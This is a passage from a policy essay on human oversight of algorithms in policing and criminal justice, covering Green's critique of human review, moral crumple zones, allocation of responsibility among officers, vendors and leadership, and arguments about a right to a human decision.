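Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these approaches requires. An agency can get round a limit on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Discretion lets officials override the tool, but most of the studies Green cites found that they do so badly. Meaningful involvement is supposed to mean that reviewers also understand the tool and think independently of it. But explanations can make people trust wrong answers more, and automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check.

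An agency buys a tool because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to spot the tool's bad predictions. Spotting those errors is harder than making a prediction, and better training would not remove that difficulty.

If reviewers don't catch a tool's mistakes, rules that rely on their review make flawed tools look safe. Green's main example is *Loomis*, in which the court relied on judges' discretion to make up for errors and bias in COMPAS. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green replies that a score that may never change a sentence is pointless, and that one that does change sentences has to be good enough to do so. The warnings the court required don't seem to help either. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi describe an experiment that gave people the same warnings and found no significant effect on their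 decisions.

Green also distrusts calls for more overrides, arguing that an agency that would trust a tool only if staff often overruled it should improve the tool or stop using it. This seems right when the flaw is hidden. If a forecast of rearrest is labelled "reoffending risk", for example, being free to overrule it doesn't help a reviewer notice the difference. But Green's position seems too strict when an officer can find the mistakes. A face search that is wrong half the time can still help solve burglaries if a detective checks every match against phone or work records before approaching anyone.

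The field evidence only partly supports Green's view of what people can do. Judges in Virginia and Kentucky often departed from risk scores, which is consistent with Green's argument that judges override tools often but mostly for the worse, by detaining people whom the tool would release. The child welfare staff in Allegheny County are better evidence against Green's view, and Green acknowledges them. The Dane County trial, published two years after Green's article, is also better evidence against it, because the judge did better than the tool alone would have.

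For the police, Green cites the London facial recognition trials, where officers judged matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. But the operators also rejected more than a third of the alerts, so they did provide some oversight, and it is too strong to say that people cannot oversee these tools. The evidence does show that nobody should assume review works until it has been tested with the particular tool and staff, and this weaker claim is enough to support Green's proposal.

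### Evidence first, then approval

Green would replace reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify a tool in writing before using it. Some uses would be rejected outright because they are unjust however accurate the tool is, and Green counts police facial recognition and predictive policing among them. Whether other uses are justified would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy tests show the tool to be.

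| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy tool** | The algorithm decides, alone or mostly. | A person decides, with the tool's help only if rigorous research shows a benefit. |
| **Untrustworthy tool** | A person decides, with the tool's help only if rigorous research shows a benefit. | A person decides alone. |

If people were to work with the tool, the agency would also need evidence that they do so well. Developers would test this first with lay people online, which is quick and cheap, and then with practitioners in a laboratory. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff responded to the tool, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

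The agency would then publish its case and could not use the tool until the public or an elected body approved. Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted a similar rule for surveillance technology in 2018. City departments there must report on a technology's uses and impacts, discuss the report at an open meeting, and get the City Council's approval.

Laboratory tests could mislead an agency. An arrangement that fails with lay people might work with professionals, as the contrast between Green and Chen's online workers and the Dane County judge suggests. The reverse is also possible. An agency would learn more from a small trial in real cases, but the trial would expose real suspects to the tool before anyone knows whether the review works. Public approval can't replace a test for bias, because voters who never expect to appear on a watchlist may readily approve one.

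### Where the blame goes

After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief agreed, saying that the fault lay in "sloppy" investigative work, not facial recognition, and that the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. Yet according to Green, the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective because they chose to put the system into use.

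*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives this pattern its name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and newspapers reported a human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the managers had kept the reactor running for weeks with a pipe they knew was causing trouble.

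The operator is not always blamed for a failure. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had seen no warning on their screens, and investigators had already spent months on the case when the story came out. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly after a sudden, well-publicised accident that the operator could apparently have done something about. Police officers often appear to have had that chance, since their names are on the arrest reports and they could, in principle, have refused.

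Elish relies on a handful of accidents and writes about public blame rather than legal liability. But *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites studies with similar findings. People blamed humans for crashes even when automation had limited their ability to intervene. They also held the occupants of fully automated cars partly responsible, apparently because they thought the occupants should have foreseen the danger.

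The way regulators certify machines can also push blame onto people. When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes Elish's point that this left only the pilots to blame. Similarly, if a police force tests only the accuracy of its face-matching software, every wrongful arrest after the software passes looks like an officer's mistake. Testing officers and software together would show whether ordinary, competent officers make the same mistake when they use it.

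Calling someone a crumple zone does not excuse them if they had real control. The term fits the custody sergeant in version A, who had no time to check, but not the Florida police, who had eight months to check where their suspect had been.

Vagle worries that police will blame AI tools for mistakes and that nobody will have to answer for them. In Vagle's account, the tools don't show how they reach their answers and present each one as final, and officers come to trust them over their own judgment. When an answer is wrong, the force can blame software that it cannot explain and that nobody can punish. Vagle calls this an "accountability sink". In Angela Lipps's case, West Fargo police pointed to a partner agency's AI tools. They apologised for any effect on public trust, but not to Lipps. The software's maker said that trained officers must always corroborate a match.

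This describes the evasions well, but secrecy about the algorithm doesn't explain why Lipps went to jail. Nobody had to understand the software to find out that she had been in Tennessee. Blaming the tool may also work less well in court than Vagle fears, since the judge in Osorio's case let the suit against the detective go ahead. But suing a detective doesn't necessarily hold whoever chose the software accountable, and neither does apologizing and blaming the software.

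### Dividing the responsibility

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) separates role responsibility (the duties an operator answers for) from causal responsibility (the operator's actual influence on the outcome). *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applies the model to a control room. If the alarm system is so much better than the operator that the best policy is always to obey it, the operator contributes nothing of their own and has no causal responsibility, even if they still have role responsibility.

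Spain's VioGén shows that responsibility can depend on whether a rating is too high or too low. Officers aren't allowed to lower a rating, so they have little responsibility for one that is too high if they filled in the form properly. They are allowed to raise it, so they are responsible for leaving it too low when they have seen signs of danger. The control-room result also assumes that the operator can't find useful information beyond what the system has, but a detective with a face match nearly always can.

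It is better to divide responsibility before anything goes wrong than to look for someone to blame afterwards. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) recommends asking in advance whether a role expects too much of the nearest operator, who is often the easiest person to sue. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists several kinds of responsibility gap, including one where nobody is in a position to prevent the harm. A police force could avoid such gaps by matching people's responsibilities to what they control, roughly as follows.

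| Who | What they control | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | The enquiries in the case and what the file says about them | Acting on an output without making checks that there was time to make |
| Supervisor | Workloads, approvals and the treatment of officers who override | Approving without looking, or punishing a reasonable override |
| Force leadership | The choice of tool, its thresholds, staffing and testing | Using a tool without evidence that officers can catch its mistakes |
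| Vendor | The software, its default settings and what buyers know about it | Hiding known faults, or selling a design that discourages checking |
| Prosecutor | The charge and disclosure to the defence | Charging on an unchecked output, or withholding the tool's limits |

These responsibilities can overlap without reducing each other. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's original automatic braking was off. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. *What's my role?* (2024) finds that the driver was to blame for not watching the road and that Uber had failed to monitor the driver's attention. Similarly, if a police chief buys an untested system and a detective ignores an alibi, both are at fault.

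Vendors have the most room to avoid their share of responsibility for errors, because they write the terms. *The AI Trapdoor Lying in Wait for Workers* (Stanley, 2025) describes an Axon product that answers officers' questions about department policy. Axon promises "policy guidance in seconds" but tells officers always to verify it against the official policy, which is the reading the product was supposed to save them. Stanley compares this with the B-17 bomber in the Second World War. Hundreds crashed on landing because exhausted pilots confused the identical levers for the landing gear and wing flaps. Differently shaped handles almost ended the crashes, which years of blaming pilots might not have done. Stanley still tells officers that they must check AI drafts, but would prefer that departments not use them for reports at all.

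Vendors make some mistakes that no officer could find. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* (2024) describes a breath-alcohol machine with 19,500 errors in its code, by one expert's count. He believed nine of them could affect a reading. The court still accepted the readings but ordered changes to the program. The chapter proposes independent testing before such evidence reaches a trial, since a lawyer can't cross-examine software. It adds that testers could examine the code in confidence to protect trade secrets.

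Prosecutors need similar tests for their own software. Tech Policy Press's *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?* asks whether an assistant built to please prosecutors would flag too little of the evidence that helps the defence. If it did, prosecutors would still have a duty to disclose the evidence it missed.

In *A Doritos Bag, a Police Response, and an AI Accountability Crisis*, Stewart calls for accountability "from the top, not blame assigned at the bottom" after a mistaken AI alert in Baltimore County. That is a useful corrective to what happened in Detroit, but an officer who had the time and power to prevent an arrest should share the blame with the chief.

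### Whether people are owed a human decision

If review rarely catches mistakes, an agency might do better to drop the reviewer and improve the tool. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq finds no general justification for a right to have a person decide. Machines usually make fewer errors than people in predictions where there is plenty of past data. Huq cites an estimate that letting an algorithm lead release decisions in domestic violence cases could cut repeat offending among those released from 20% to 10%. Human decision-makers also generalise from groups, so they don't always treat people as individuals. Even if algorithms give the state too much power, individuals separately demanding a human reviewer are unlikely to change that.

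Huq tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the tool would have to avoid flawed training data and meet the industry's usual standards of performance. Huq would also rely on frequent audits rather than on complaints from the people affected. A suspect could reasonably prefer these protections to a tired sergeant's approval. Insisting on human judgment can also leave people worse off. Under community pressure, Flint, Michigan, gave up an effective tool for finding defective water pipes, and the people who then made the decisions found far fewer.

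But Huq excludes decisions with a moral component and questions whose outcomes can't be measured well. These exceptions cover a great deal of police work. A prosecutor has to decide whether a charge is in the public interest, and a sergeant has to decide how much risk justifies keeping someone in a cell overnight. Risk tools are often trained on arrests, which are a poor measure of offending. The right Huq proposes would therefore suit the prediction within a custody decision better than the decision itself.

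Cass Sunstein and others argue more broadly that algorithms will decide better than people, who are biased, inconsistent and prone to mental shortcuts. Solove and Matsumi call this the "Awful Human Argument" and reply that machines make a different decision rather than a better version of the same one, because they favour whatever is easy to count. A tool can estimate how likely a man is to reoffend but not how much that should matter to his sentence, and people who see the estimate may stop considering the second question. Solove and Matsumi also argue that human inconsistency can reduce the harm of bias, whereas an algorithm repeats the same bias in every case.

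The reply is strong for charging and sentencing, where there may be no single right answer. It is much weaker for a face match, because the man either was at the bank or wasn't. The point about inconsistency is also doubtful. A man whom a harsh sergeant locks up gains nothing from knowing that the next sergeant would have released him, and a force can correct a tool's biased threshold for everyone at once if it notices the bias.

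Others want a human to decide however accurate the machine is. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* would keep a human in the loop when courts decide guilt, partly to protect mercy and dignity, because mechanically applied rules sometimes produce unjust results. Even if a tool could predict perfectly which shoplifters would steal again, a human would still need to decide whether to prosecute them. A prosecutor might drop the case against a mother who took baby milk, even if the tool predicted that she would do it again.

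This is a good reason to have someone who can show mercy, but not someone who only clicks "agree". It also gives little support to officials who use their discretion to be harsher than the tool. Mercy can also be unfair, as in Virginia, where judges showed more of it to white defendants than to Black defendants with the same high score.

A related argument is that the state should judge people on what they did, not on statistics about others. Huq illustrates the difference with a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone who looks at the screen and someone who only knows the odds may both believe it is blue, but only the first would have changed their belief if the screen had been another colour. Punishing people on the odds can't deter them, because the odds stay the same whatever they do. Huq thinks this matters more for blame than for prediction. The argument would rule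 out charging someone because of a high risk score, however accurate, but would still allow machine evidence such as a fingerprint comparison, whose result depends on who touched the object.

### The choices open to an agency

An agency can keep the tool and give officers a tested role in checking it. It should have evidence that decisions are better with the tool than without it, and that officers correct more mistakes than they add. Both are most likely where officers have information the tool lacks, as the Allegheny staff did from speaking to callers. If tests show that officers miss most mistakes only because they have two minutes per case, the agency should try giving them more time before it gives up on the officers or the tool.

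A force can instead restrict the tool to uses where somebody can correct a mistake before it hurts anyone. This suits tools whose errors are common but easy to discover. A force might allow face searches but forbid an arrest until independent evidence supports the match, or allow AI drafts only for minor incidents where the officer can replay the recording. Reviewers then don't have to be good at spotting errors on a screen, as long as the outside check is good and actually happens. A rule alone is not enough, since nearly every force already calls a match only a lead. The system could block arrest requests until someone has entered the corroborating evidence, and a supervisor could check that a sample of the entries is true.

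An agency can also automate a decision openly and offer an appeal to someone who can cancel it. This could suit speeding fines from cameras, because the rule is simple and the agency can refund the money. The agency should first have evidence that the tool makes few mistakes and that human reviewers add more than they correct. Michigan's false fraud accusations show the risk of skipping that test. Green also objects that appeals rely on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to complain. A low appeal rate is therefore weak evidence that the decisions are right, and the agency should check a random sample itself. Open automation is a poor choice for arrests and detention, because a successful appeal can't undo time already spent in a cell.

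Finally, the agency can decide not to use the tool, which is the right choice if the tool predicts the wrong thing, if nobody can find its mistakes in time, or if the use would be unjust even without mistakes. For example, better review would not help someone whom an accurate camera network tracks to every political meeting. Refusing a tool does harm when unaided officers make more mistakes than they would with it, so the agency should also measure how often unaided officers make mistakes. If it has no evidence either way, Green's burden of proof is a sensible default for decisions that can put someone in a cell. Under that default, the agency keeps the tool out of live cases, except in a limited trial with extra checks, until it can show that people are better off with the tool.
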